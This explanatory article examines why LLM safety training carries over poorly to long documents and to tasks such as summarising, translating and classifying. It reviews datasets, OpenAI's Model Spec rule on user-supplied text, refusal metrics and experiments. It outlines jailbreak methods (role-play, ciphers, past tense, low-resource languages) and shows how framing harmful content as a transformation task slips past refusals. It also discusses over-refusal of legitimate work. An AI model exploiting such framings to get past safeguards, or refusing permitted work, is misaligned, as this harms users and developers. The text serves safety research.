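# Why safety training carries over poorly to long documents and to tasks other than question answering

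## How safety training teaches refusal, and what its examples leave out

Safety training teaches a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Most of its examples are short questions and instructions in which someone asks for something they shouldn't get, and the correct response is a refusal. But people also ask chat models to summarise contracts, translate letters, label thousands of comments, and use software tools to work through folders of files. Harmful content turns up in these tasks too, and a model that reliably refuses a blunt question may comply when the same content appears in a text to translate or on page thirty of a report. It may also refuse harmless work.

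Much of the explanation lies in what the training examples contain, and that is easiest to see by following a model through its making.

### From raw text to refusal

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions. Commercial developers publish little about the details, but the open-source project LLM360 published nearly everything about its model K2. *LLM360 K2* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model has 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, textbooks and code.

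A pre-trained model continues text and does not reliably answer requests. Instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with good responses, makes it answer them reliably. K2's developers used about a million chat samples, 300,000 mathematics and reasoning samples, and three million samples from FLAN, a Google collection that covers translation, summarising and question answering. So after instruction tuning, the model has had a lot of practice at reworking texts that other people supply.

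Safety training then follows, or runs alongside. In its simplest, supervised form, developers pair harmful prompts with refusals and train the model to reproduce them. A model that saw nothing else would soon refuse everything, so they mix in harmless prompts with proper answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that such training drives down as a weighted sum:

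L(θ) = α · Σ ℓ(h, r; θ) + (1 − α) · Σ ℓ(b, a; θ)

The symbol θ stands for the model's parameters. The left-hand sum runs over every harmful prompt h with its refusal r, and the right-hand sum runs over every benign prompt b with its answer a. The loss ℓ measures how far the model is from producing the wanted response. In plain supervised training, it is the negative logarithm of the model's probability of that response, which is near zero when the response is almost certain and grows as the response becomes less likely. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the refusals count relative to the answers, and at α = 1 the benign examples have no effect.

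Xue and colleagues measured the effect of the weight α. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, remove the harmful part of harmful training prompts and keep the rest. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet legally. Before safety training, an "uncensored" variant of Meta's Llama 3 refused 3.6% of these harmless prompts. It refused all of them after training with α = 1, and 71% after training with α = 0.2.

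The weight has a limited effect because the formula doesn't constrain prompts that appear in neither sum. When the harmless half of the data came from Alpaca, a general instruction set (about 22,000 samples), the same model refused 96% of the problems in GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics questions. With 248 harmless prompts modelled on the harmful ones, it refused only 1% of them but answered somewhat more harmful requests. A model has to extrapolate to prompts unlike its examples, and it can refuse too many of them as easily as too few.

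The other main form of safety training uses judgements about responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators compare two responses to a prompt, developers train a separate reward model to predict which one the annotators prefer, and they then adjust the chat model so that its responses score well. Developers can also score safety separately. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset in which each of 30,000 entries has a prompt, two candidate responses, and separate preferences for usefulness and safety. Some developers replace the learned score with a fixed rule that checks whether a response is harmful. In every variant, the model gets feedback only on the prompts its developers chose.

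Developers also no longer teach only refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave o3 refusal training but trained GPT-5 Thinking on "safe completions", an approach that centres on whether the output is safe. This approach seems better suited to work on supplied texts, where an alarming input can call for a harmless output, but it still needs examples of such work.

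### What the examples contain

The fine-tuning mixture can be very lopsided, as it was for the first version of K2 Chat. Its developers list about 4.3 million samples, of which about 2,400 concerned safety or cultural norms. Most of those 2,400 came from Do-Not-Answer, a set of questions that a model should decline. Questions in the Do-Not-Answer portion had an average length of 14.5, compared with 727 in FLAN. Liu and colleagues don't state the unit, but the FLAN questions were about fifty times as long whichever unit they used.

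That version proved fragile on safety, and the team built a much larger set with three components:

- Direct attacks are plain harmful requests. Six expert annotators wrote about 1,200 of them across more than 120 categories of harm, and a team of 54 then used language models to produce another 50,000. The developers added several public datasets.
- Adversarial attacks are the same sort of request in disguise: wrapped in a role-play, put into cipher, moved into the past tense, translated into a language with little training data.
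- Over-refusal prompts look dangerous and are not. "How to kill a python process" is the team's own example. There are 33,893 of these.

The new data raised the average share of safe responses across 17 test sets from 51.5% to 77.5%, and from 20.5% to 63.5% on HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. On one test, the share rose only from 54.6% to 56.6%. In that test, the model's instructions contain a secret, such as a password, and the user tries to extract it. A plausible explanation is that the danger there lies in the relation between two pieces of text, while in most of the training prompts it lies in the request itself. The three components thoroughly vary the kind of harm and how it is disguised, but none is designed to vary the task by putting the harmful content in a document and having the user ask the model to do something with it.

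Public datasets look much the same. Safety-Tuned Llamas, often used for supervised training, has 2,483 instruction-response pairs, and BeaverTails has 333,963 question-answer pairs in 14 categories of harm, according to *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025). *Multitask Mayhem* (Jan, AlDahoul and colleagues, 2024) observes that Safety-Tuned Llamas covers many kinds of violation but only one kind of task, writing new text, and that most other safety-tuning datasets have the same limit.

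*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open safety datasets. Of these, 88 consist of chat-style questions and instructions, 24 of multiple-choice questions and 9 of sentences to complete. These figures are better evidence of format than of task, because an "instruction" could be to summarise something. They also reflect testing more than training, since 112 of the datasets are for evaluation only and just six consist of good exchanges written for models to learn from. The private data of the large commercial developers may be broader, but outsiders cannot check.

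Safety datasets sometimes leave out requests that depend on a document. HarmBench includes some requests that come with a supporting text, but *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) excluded them when turning HarmBench into templates for a multilingual safety set, because the prompt alone does not define the harm and the template method handles such cases badly. This was a reasonable engineering decision, and probably a common one, since a self-contained request is easier to paraphrase, translate, label and turn into many variants than one that makes sense only alongside a long document.

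Length is the easiest part of this to measure. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) gives token counts for HarmBench and for the test portion of WildJailbreak. WildJailbreak's training portion pairs 82,728 disguised harmful prompts with refusals and adds 78,710 disguised harmless prompts. Two groups have since built sets of long examples to fill the gap, both named *LongSafety*. Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) made a benchmark, and Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made a training set.

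| Dataset | Examples | Average length | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, direct requests | 400 | 18 tokens | 39 tokens |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmful prompts | 2,000 | 142 tokens | 614 tokens |
| WildJailbreak, disguised harmless prompts | 210 | 191 tokens | 601 tokens |
| LongSafety benchmark (Lu and colleagues) | 1,543 | 5,424 words | not given |
| LongSafety training set (Huang and colleagues) | about 17,000 | 40,900 tokens | not given |

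Even the disguises, which are meant to bury a request in other material, are rarely longer than a page. The average example in the long training set is about a thousand times as long as HarmBench's longest request.

### Three ways to leave the training data behind

An input is out of distribution when it differs from the examples a model was trained on. Getting models to do well on such inputs is a basic problem in machine learning, and it has no general solution. Three kinds of difference matter for safety training.

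An input can differ from the safety training data in its task, its answer format, its length, or all three at once. The task prompt, the instruction that says what to do with a text, may ask for a summary or a translation, whereas the safety examples asked for something new. A refusal fits easily into free prose but has no obvious place when the model may output only a letter from A to D or a line of machine-readable code. Length means how much text the model receives, whether or not the harmful part grows.

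A hundred-word leaflet might claim that the people of the next valley are born thieves and that no landlord should rent to them. A user can bring this leaflet to a model in at least five ways.

| The request | What the model would write | How it departs from a typical safety example |
|---|---|---|
| "Write a leaflet saying that people from the next valley are thieves." | The leaflet | It does not |
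| "Summarise this leaflet in two sentences." | The claim, shortened | Task |
| "Translate this leaflet into French." | The whole claim, in French | Task |
| "Is this leaflet hostile, neutral or friendly? Answer in one word." | "Hostile" | Task and answer format |
| "Here is the residents' association's file, fifty pages. Summarise it." | A summary in which the claim may or may not appear | Task and length |

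The leaflet's message is the same in every row, but only the top row resembles most of the safety data. The rows also differ in how much harm an answer could do. The French translation produces a leaflet that someone could use, whereas a moderator needs the one-word label to take the leaflet down, so a model would be wrong to refuse to provide it. Developers' rules for user-supplied text help determine which of the five requests a model should decline, but the training data give the model little practice at telling these cases apart.

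### Mismatched generalisation

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, gave this problem its usual name, mismatched generalisation. Pre-training uses more text, and more varied text, than safety training does, so a model learns many abilities that its safety training never covers. When a harmful request calls on one of these abilities, the ability carries over but the refusal does not, so the model complies competently. K2 Chat's first data mixture has this imbalance, with three million samples of tasks such as translation and summarising, and a couple of thousand short questions that the model should decline.

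Wei and colleagues separate this from competing objectives, where the training to follow instructions conflicts with the training to refuse. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. A model that obeys "Translate the following" when the text is harmful may never have learned to refuse harmful translations, or it may have learned to but still follow the clear, ordinary instruction. The first problem calls for new training examples, while the second might only need more weight on existing ones. In related research on agents that learn by trial and error, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal, and argues that this can be more dangerous than incompetence.

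Language offers a recent parallel, since most safety data are in English. Neuwinger and colleagues tested models on harmful prompts in 60 languages. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, gave a harmful answer to none of the 200 original English prompts but to 13.7% of the translated variants, as mismatched generalisation predicts. But Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's rate was lower in translation (5.3%) than in English (13.0%), and Qwen3.5-27B's stayed below 1% throughout. The mismatch therefore depends on the model, and some developers have evidently found training that carries over better to other languages.

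More safety data alone may not close the gap. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) reports experiments in which student models learned to imitate either a safe or an unsafe teacher, in quadcopter navigation and in customer-management work by a language-model agent. The students copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but those with a safe teacher had considerably more trouble carrying the behaviour over to new tasks. If chat models are similar, refusal would generalize less well than skill even from an equal number of examples, and developers would have to add safety examples for new tasks more or less one at a time.

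Length fits the idea of mismatched generalisation least well, because the idea assumes that a model keeps its abilities when the input changes. With very long inputs, it often does not. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) reports that some agents lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens, on both harmless and harmful tasks, and suggests that training on mostly short sequences may be one reason. A model impaired in this way may fail to refuse a harmful request and then fail to carry it out.

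## When a refusal is right, and how refusal rates are measured

A model may be right to translate a hateful leaflet on request. If its developer wants it to translate such texts, refusing would be a mistake, and a high refusal rate on these translations would be a fault. Comparing refusal rates across tasks therefore requires a standard for what the model should have done, and developers don't all set the same one.

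### OpenAI's rule on user-supplied text

OpenAI has published an explicit rule about content that users supply. It appears in the Model Spec, a regularly revised document that describes how the company's models should behave. The first draft, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), has rules against such things as illegal activity, instructions for chemical and biological weapons, and the disclosure of private information. It makes an exception for content the user has supplied, which the assistant should never refuse to transform or analyse. The exception applies only if the model adds no significant new information and the user supplies the content directly, in a message or an uploaded file, rather than giving a web address or a book title. Read literally, the exception allowed the model to translate a recipe for a nerve agent that a user had pasted into a message.

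OpenAI later narrowed the exception. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version of the Model Spec bars the model from transforming "prohibited" content, which covers only sexual content involving minors. The model may still transform "restricted" content, which includes hazardous information and sensitive personal data.

In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) spelled the rule out. The model should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode, format or correct text that the user provides, even if the output would normally be off limits as restricted content or as sensitive content, such as erotica and gore. Several limits apply:

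- The model may use only material from the user's text. It may not fill in missing parts, refine dangerous details, or correct instructions that someone means to use for harm.
- Good causes earn no exemption. A researcher can't get new disallowed material by explaining what the research is for.
- Every other policy stays in force. One of them tells the model to refuse a user who reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would have given someone else the same information.
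- The rule covers information and not actions, so a model with tools may not do something forbidden because the user calls it a "translation" of a text.

OpenAI has revised the Spec three times since then. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for December 2025 and August 2026 list no change to this rule, and neither does the October 2026 note, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. The rule has probably changed little.

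The Spec also gives a standard for excessive refusal. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company meant the February 2025 version to cover every reason its models should refuse, so a refusal for any other reason is an error by OpenAI's own standard. The models may not meet this standard. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, and says that training can't cover every case and that models may generalise from their training in unintended ways.

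The rule on transformation comes with two examples, both unchanged since 2024. In one, a user asks for a German translation of a question about where to buy cannabis. In the other, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. The model should comply with both requests. Neither example settles the case of the hateful leaflet. OpenAI has a separate rule against hateful content about protected groups, which allows such content only in critical, analytical or educational contexts. The rule on transformation overrides only the policies on restricted and sensitive content, so it is hard to say whether the model should translate the whole leaflet into French when given no context.

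Anthropic seems to rely less on such rules. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Under Anthropic's approach, the right response to a translation request presumably depends more on judgement about the particular case. This may produce better decisions, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell which refusals are errors.

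### The case for complying, and its weak points

OpenAI mainly argues that a user who already has a text gains little when a model reworks it. Many other tools can translate, encode, format and spell-check, so a refusal prevents very little. Many of these requests are also legitimate. Moderators have to classify thousands of abusive comments, court translators have to translate threats exactly, and historians of propaganda have to summarise it.

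The same output can also have both legitimate and harmful uses. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) gives the example of phishing emails, which a security company may want for training a filter and a scammer may want to send. A model often can't tell from the prompt which kind of user wrote it. OpenAI therefore relies partly on measures outside the model to prevent misuse, such as monitoring for unusual activity and blocking particular requests.

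The argument is weakest where it assumes that anyone who has a text can already use it. Someone who reads no Russian can do little with a Russian explosives manual until a model translates it. A procedure may be scattered over three hundred pages, and a good summary puts it on one. The summary adds nothing to the source, so it arguably stays within OpenAI's limits, but it is more useful to a bomb-maker. Even the alumni spreadsheet would be more useful to a spammer than the original file. Translation can also give a text new readers, since people who can't read the original leaflet could read a French version. OpenAI's list of transformations that other tools can perform does not include summarising.

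The case for complying is strongest for classification, which yields only a label, and weakest for summaries and translations of dangerous technical material. A low refusal rate is therefore mostly good on a classification test, but on a translation test it could be good or bad, depending on the texts and the developer's policy.

An intermediate refusal rate is hard to defend under any policy. Suppose a model refuses 60% of requests to translate a set of leaflets that are all about equally hateful. Whether or not the developer wants such texts translated, the model is handling a large share of the requests wrongly. Most likely, it never learned a consistent rule for them. Such evidence is useful even to people who disagree about what the rule should be.

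### Four rates and what they count

Researchers report four main rates, which have different numerators and often different denominators.

| Measure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | Requests that the model declines | All requests in the test |
| Block rate | Inputs that the model, or a filter in front of it, declines to process | All inputs in the test |
| Attack success rate | Harmful prompts that the model answers | Harmful prompts |
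| Over-refusal rate | Harmless requests that the model declines | Harmless requests |

The name "attack success rate" can mislead, because researchers also use it when the prompts are plain requests rather than attacks. Nor is it always 100% minus the refusal rate. Suppose a model receives 100 harmful prompts, refuses 60, gives harmful answers to 25, and responds to the other 15 with something else, such as harmless background information or incoherent text. The refusal rate is 60%. The attack success rate is 25% if only harmful answers count as successes, and 40% if every response other than a refusal does. Long inputs can widen the gap between these two figures, because they impair some models' abilities.

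Over-refusal has to accompany the other rates. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero and is useless.

*SG-Bench* (Mou, Zhang and Ye, 2024) defines its own "failure rate" and reports it for 13 models on several kinds of task. When a model writes free text, its failure rate is the share of responses that a judge model considers harmful. When it has to pick the better of two answers, or label an answer safe or unsafe, its failure rate is the share of items it gets wrong, and refusing to choose counts as wrong. Refusing can therefore lower a model's failure rate on free text but raise it on multiple choice.

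Refusals are even harder to count in newer models. OpenAI says that in September 2025 it changed the Spec's refusal style to safe completion, the approach it used for GPT-5 Thinking. If a user asks for a pamphlet to recruit young people to ISIS, for example, the model should decline to write it, then explain how such pamphlets work and how to spot someone who is being radicalised. Scorers might reasonably disagree about whether this is a refusal or an answer. Refusal rates for models trained this way are therefore not directly comparable with those for older models, and measuring the harm in the output is probably more informative.

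### Keywords, judge models and people

The easiest way to detect a refusal is to search the response for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Anyone can repeat the search and get the same figure, but the method fails when a model's opening words don't match what it then does. In one example of a bad response from the October 2025 Spec, a user who intends to build a bomb asks for the volume of a sphere. The model declines to help with bombs but then calculates the volume, and a keyword search would count this as a refusal.

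Responses that mix caution and harm are common. Mou and colleagues tested five models on disguised harmful prompts and found that 32% to 53% of each model's harmful responses included an ethical or legal reminder. Not every reminder contains a typical refusal phrase, but some surely do.

Keyword matching has further problems with transformation tasks. A faithful translation of a letter that says "I'm sorry, I can't" contains the phrase without being a refusal. A model that has just been working in French may refuse in French, and an English keyword list will miss the refusal.

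In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models through 60,112 scored evaluations, partly to see whether safety scores change when software around a model splits up its work or adds steps to it. A language model judged the free-text answers. A keyword-based refusal classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of the five exploratory findings. Five findings are too few to show how often keywords mislead in general, and the judge model can err too. But a scoring method that can reverse a result is a serious problem for this subject, where the results are mostly differences between two rates.

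A judge model reads the whole response and decides whether it is a refusal or whether it is harmful. This handles mixed responses better, but judges differ in strictness. Mou and colleagues mainly used LlamaGuard-7B, a classifier built to detect unsafe content. They then had three general chat models judge responses to the same set of disguised harmful prompts. The table gives each tested model's failure rate under each judge.

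| Tested model | LlamaGuard | GPT-4 | ChatGPT | Claude 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.48% | 13.21% | 28.96% | 29.31% |
| ChatGPT | 14.86% | 16.19% | 38.74% | 29.83% |
| InternLM2-7B | 30.28% | 32.38% | 41.20% | 45.11% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 34.82% | 36.42% | 41.92% | 55.16% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 37.94% | 49.13% | 53.06% | 59.79% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.88% | 61.28% | 64.91% | 70.54% |

Llama-2-7B's measured failure rate is nearly three times as high when Claude 3 is the judge as when LlamaGuard is. Mou and colleagues point out that all four judges rank the six models in the same order, which is reassuring for identifying the safest model, but the size of the differences between models depends on the judge. ChatGPT fails more often than Llama-2-7B by about ten percentage points when ChatGPT is the judge, and by half a point when Claude 3 is. A study that scored questions with one judge and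 summaries with another could therefore find a large task effect where none exists.

Researchers usually check both methods against human judgment, but human labeling is slow and expensive, so they tend to have people label only a sample. Mou and colleagues compared LlamaGuard with human annotators on 300 queries from each of two datasets and found 93.92% agreement. That comparison tested judgments of whether a query was harmful, which is easier to judge than whether a long response is.

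For transformation tasks, the judge also needs to see the source text. A faithful summary of a hateful leaflet contains a hateful claim, and a judge that sees only the summary may well mark it as harmful. Under OpenAI's rule, the test is whether the model added anything to what the user supplied, which requires comparing the output with the source. When a study reports that a model produced harmful summaries, readers need to know whether the judge assessed everything in the summaries or only what the model added.

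### Separating the effect of task from the effect of length

Even with perfect scoring, a comparison can mislead if two things change at once. Suppose a researcher takes a set of harmful texts like the leaflet and tests a model on four tasks: writing the text from a short request, summarising it with no other material, writing it when the request comes after fifty pages of unrelated material, and summarising a fifty-page file that contains it. The refusal rates below are invented.

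| | Question | Summary | Change due to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short input | 90% | 65% | −25 points |
| Long input | 80% | 60% | −20 points |
| Change due to length | −10 points | −5 points | |

Switching from questions to summaries (within each row) lowers the refusal rate by 25 points for short inputs and 20 for long ones, an average of 22.5. Switching from short to long inputs (within each column) lowers it by 10 points for questions and 5 for summaries, an average of 7.5.

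Now suppose the researcher had tested only short questions and long summaries. The refusal rate would fall from 90% to 60%. Length accounts for about a quarter of that fall, but the researcher could easily attribute all 30 points to it. A developer who accepted that conclusion might spend a training budget on long questions and leave most of the problem in place.

The combined effect in this invented example is also smaller than the sum of the two separate effects. Moving from a short question to a short summary lowers the refusal rate by 25 points, and moving from a short question to a long one lowers it by 10. Making both changes lowers it by 30 points, to 60%, rather than by 35, to 55%. Length matters less here once the task has already lowered the refusal rate, and only a test with all four cells can detect that.

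Small samples can hide the smaller effects. If each cell has n prompts, and p and q are the refusal rates in two cells, the 95% margin of error on the difference between them is roughly

1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n ]

With 100 different prompts in each cell, the margin of error for the difference between short and long summaries is about 13 points, so the 5-point difference could easily be chance. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 700 prompts per cell. The 25-point effect of task on short inputs has a margin of about 11 points, so it would be detectable even with 100 prompts per cell. Using the same harmful content in every cell, as a matched comparison does, usually narrows these margins because differences between the texts largely cancel out.

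The same four cells are worth running with harmless texts. Suppose the model refuses 90% of harmful short questions and 65% of harmful short summaries. If it refuses 30% of harmless short questions and 5% of harmless short summaries, refusal has fallen by 25 points for both harmful and harmless requests, and the model has become more willing to comply in general. If it instead refuses 5% of the harmless requests in both tasks, the gap between harmful and harmless shrinks from 85 points to 60, and the model has become worse at telling them apart. Results from the harmful prompts alone can't distinguish these two cases.

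## Experiments that change the task: summarising, translating, classifying and coding

Researchers have tested the effect of the task in two ways. Some use the same harmful texts for every task. Others write a separate set of harmful prompts for each task, which is easy to do and gives more striking results, but those results are harder to interpret because the content can change along with the task.

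### Separate prompts for each task

In 2024, Jan and colleagues gave 205 harmful prompts to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.1-8B. Of these, 50 were requests for text, 51 for code, 49 for a translation and 55 for a classification. The team also tested three other open models. Developers have long since replaced all six models, so the results are mainly of historical interest. The table gives the attack success rates before the team's own training.

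| Model | Text | Code | Translation | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 12% | 91.8% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 14.3% | 23.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 39.2% | 29.4% | 80.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 5.8% | 18.4% | 21.8% |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0% | 56.8% | 24.4% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3-mini | 0% | 10% | 61.2% | 23.6% |

Every model refused every direct request for harmful text, and every model answered some of the prompts for each of the other tasks. The models differed in which task they answered most often: translation for GPT-4o-mini and Phi-3-mini, and classification for the other four. Some of the gaps could be due to chance. Llama-3.1-8B's rates for code and translation differ by about 10 points, but with some 50 prompts per task the margin of error is about 18 points. Several of the percentages don't correspond to a whole number of the stated prompts, so they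 are best treated as approximate.

The judge, GPT-4o, used each prompt and response to classify the response as an answer or a refusal. An answer counted even if it was wrong or incomplete, or if a refusal followed it. Three people also labelled the responses, and the judge's labels matched the majority label for 92% to 97% of each model's responses. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.83 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect. The judge therefore detected refusals well overall, although Jan and colleagues don't report its accuracy for each task. It did not assess whether answers were harmful.

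The prompts are a bigger problem than the judge. Jan and colleagues wrote the text prompts from a list of uses that Meta prohibits, including a request for social media posts that glamorise drugs. They based the code prompts on common kinds of malware. The translation and classification prompts came mostly from ToxiGen, a dataset of statements about minority groups, many of them implicitly hateful, and CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentences that express stereotypes. The published examples include an abusive French tweet to translate and a classification question about whether men or women are always too sensitive.

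So the content changed whenever the task did. A model that refused anything above a certain level of danger, whatever the task, might refuse to write ransomware but translate the tweet. It would then appear to have weaker safety training for translation. Another problem is that the question about men and women contains no text to classify. The model has to choose between two options, and the judge would count either choice as a successful attack.

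Many of the answers may also have been legitimate. GPT-4o-mini's 91.8% on translation was close to the correct result under OpenAI's first Model Spec, published the same year.

Content alone can change refusal rates by as much as anything in the table. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that this Anthropic model refused questions on five of eight biomedical tests, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. One test, RareBench, always asks the model to diagnose a rare disease, yet the model refused nearly all the cases of inborn metabolic disease and answered far more of those involving autoimmune disease in adults.

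Text and code prompts are somewhat easier to compare, since both are short requests for something new. Gemma-1.1-7B and Llama-3.1-8B refused all the text prompts but answered 57% and 39% of the code prompts, respectively. The code prompts name programming languages and libraries, as ordinary programming requests do, which may make refusal less likely. But they also concern different harms from the text prompts. In a matched comparison, researchers would request the same malware twice, once as a written explanation and once as a program.

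### The same documents in eight tasks

Fu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, paired the same documents with different instructions. To get long texts that a safety-trained model would normally refuse to write, they used an automated attack to make two open models, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, answer harmful questions, such as how to commit tax fraud. Filtering left 6,985 documents.

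They then gave the documents to two Llama 2 chat models with task prompts from FLAN, the instruction collection that also went into K2. In one condition, the model received the document without an instruction. The table gives the share of documents that Llama-2-7B processed rather than refused, for three subsets of 1,000 documents each. One subset covers varied topics, and the other two contain the documents that a toxicity classifier scored highest and lowest.

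| Instruction | Varied topics | Most toxic | Least toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise | 31.6% | 17.4% | 39.0% |
| Correct the capital letters | 24.3% | 7.1% | 30.6% |
| Label the sentiment | 19.2% | 10.5% | 31.4% |
| No instruction | 17.2% | 7.2% | 24.1% |
| Label the topic | 17.0% | 7.1% | 25.4% |
| Predict the next sentence | 11.3% | 5.1% | 21.2% |
| Answer a question about the text | 10.2% | 9.4% | 23.6% |
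| Translate into Chinese | 10.1% | 2.3% | 19.0% |

In every column, the model processed the largest share of documents when asked to summarise and the smallest when asked to translate. On the varied topics, asking for a summary nearly doubled the share compared with giving no instruction, and asking for a translation cut it by two fifths. Because the documents were identical, the instruction must have caused the difference. On a fourth set, 1,000 long harmful answers from BeaverTails, the share was slightly higher for sentiment labelling (34.9%) than for summarising (34.4%), and much lower for translation (7.7%).

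How often the model refused a task did not match how harmful the output was. Fu and colleagues scored the outputs with a harm classifier. Summaries, translations and texts with corrected capitals scored highest, and all of these keep much of the original. Sentiment labels scored lowest, so a sensible policy would be most permissive about them. Yet the model was more willing to summarise a document on varied topics than to label its sentiment. It was also more than twice as willing to reproduce a document with its capitals corrected as to translate it.

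Fu and colleagues detected refusals by searching for set phrases, so they may have counted some refusals in Chinese as translations. Correcting that error would lower translation's figure further, so it can't explain why translation came last. The search might also have made the opposite error, which could matter more, by counting a translation with an added English warning as a refusal.

The pattern also depends on the model refusing fairly often. Vicuna-7B, ChatGLM2-6B and Falcon-7B processed nearly every document in every task, so Fu and colleagues left them out of the comparison. They tested a few documents on GPT-4 and saw a pattern similar to Llama 2's.

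Their explanation is essentially mismatched generalisation, which fits the results for summarising. But instruction tuning also covers translation, the task Llama 2 refused most often. Mismatched generalisation can explain why refusal rates vary between tasks, but it doesn't predict which tasks a model will refuse most. Llama 2's developers may have included some harmful translation requests in its safety training, or the model may have learned to associate translation with attempts to disguise a request. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

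### Results from newer models

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger matched comparison of nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the leading models at the start of 2026. The researchers used an open model without safety training to write 1,357 harmful texts in ten categories, averaging about 311 tokens. They combined each text with each of nine tasks, which produced 12,213 responses per model.

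They used OpenAI's moderation classifier to count harmful outputs rather than refusals. The classifier agreed with human annotators on about 81% of a sample of 600 responses. The table gives the average share of harmful outputs across the nine models.

| Task | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|
| Translate the text | 51.2% |
| Summarise it | 40.0% |
| Explain it | 35.2% |
| Write a story from it | 32.5% |
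| Polish it | 31.9% |
| Extend it | 26.8% |
| Turn it into material to spread | 14.5% |
| Write something new in its style | 9.5% |
| Write posts on its topic | 7.1% |

Translation has the highest rate of harmful output here, whereas Llama 2 refused translation most in the experiment by Fu and colleagues. Part of the reason is that the measure here counts harmful outputs, not refusals. A complete translation of a harmful text is nearly always harmful, but a model can write harmless posts on the same topic, so the 7.1% in the bottom row doesn't mean that the models refused the other 92.9% of those requests. The two experiments also tested different models. Qwen3, an open model, produced harmful translations of 95.6% of the texts, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 61.4%, so they must have carried out most or all of the task for those texts. In Fu and colleagues' experiment, Llama-2-7B translated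 only about a tenth of the documents on varied topics.

Content affected the rate of harmful outputs about as much as the task did. On average, a hateful text produced harmful outputs in 0.9 of the nine tasks (10%), and a text with graphic violence did so in 4.8 (53%). This difference is almost as large as the one between the top and bottom of the table. An experiment that changes content and task together could therefore find a large difference even if the task had no effect.

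It is hard to tell which way this biased the results of Jan and colleagues. Their translation prompts were mostly hateful or abusive, and the newer experiment found the fewest harmful outputs in the hate category, so their translation figures might have been even higher with other content. But many of their prompts were mild stereotypes rather than severe abuse, which suggests the figures might instead have been lower with other content.

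Chu and colleagues also found that GPT-5.2 produced harmful outputs more often (35.5% across all tasks) than the older GPT-4 Turbo (21.7%), and concluded that the newer model was less safe in this respect. GPT-5.2 may instead have been better at following OpenAI's rule on user-supplied text. But that rule doesn't cover adding harmful detail, so it is harder to defend the harmful outputs GPT-5.2 produced for 35.4% of the texts it was asked to extend. Chu and colleagues hold models to a stricter standard than OpenAI's, the code of ethics of an international translators' association, which they read as requiring translators to refuse material that could harm the public.

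A smaller experiment in the same work tested whether models treat supplied text more leniently than their own knowledge. Chu and colleagues gave six models 94 hateful texts and asked for posts about a fictional character. The models could use only the supplied text in one condition, and could also draw on what they had learned in training in the other. Human annotators judged the results.

Restricting the models to the supplied text raised the share of harmful posts by 32 percentage points for GPT-4 Turbo, 23 for Vicuna, 13 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 9 for Gemma. Llama 2 and Llama 3 produced no harmful posts in either condition. Chu and colleagues conclude that models apply less scrutiny to text from users. The result fits that view, but the unrestricted models might simply have diluted the hateful material with milder content from their own knowledge.

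The same six models could often recognise harmful text when told to look for it. When simply told to translate, GPT-3.5 Turbo produced harmful translations of all 94 texts. When told to check the text for safety first, it did so for 27.7% of them, and each of the other five models did so for less than 5%. This suggests that the models sometimes complied because they didn't apply an ability they already had. But the instruction to check also implied that a refusal would be welcome, so the result doesn't show what the models would have done if they had noticed the harm unprompted.

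Chu and colleagues found no translation examples in a sample of 500 entries from hh-rlhf, a large public collection of human preferences used in safety training. Such examples are therefore rare or absent in the full dataset.

### Refusals of legitimate work

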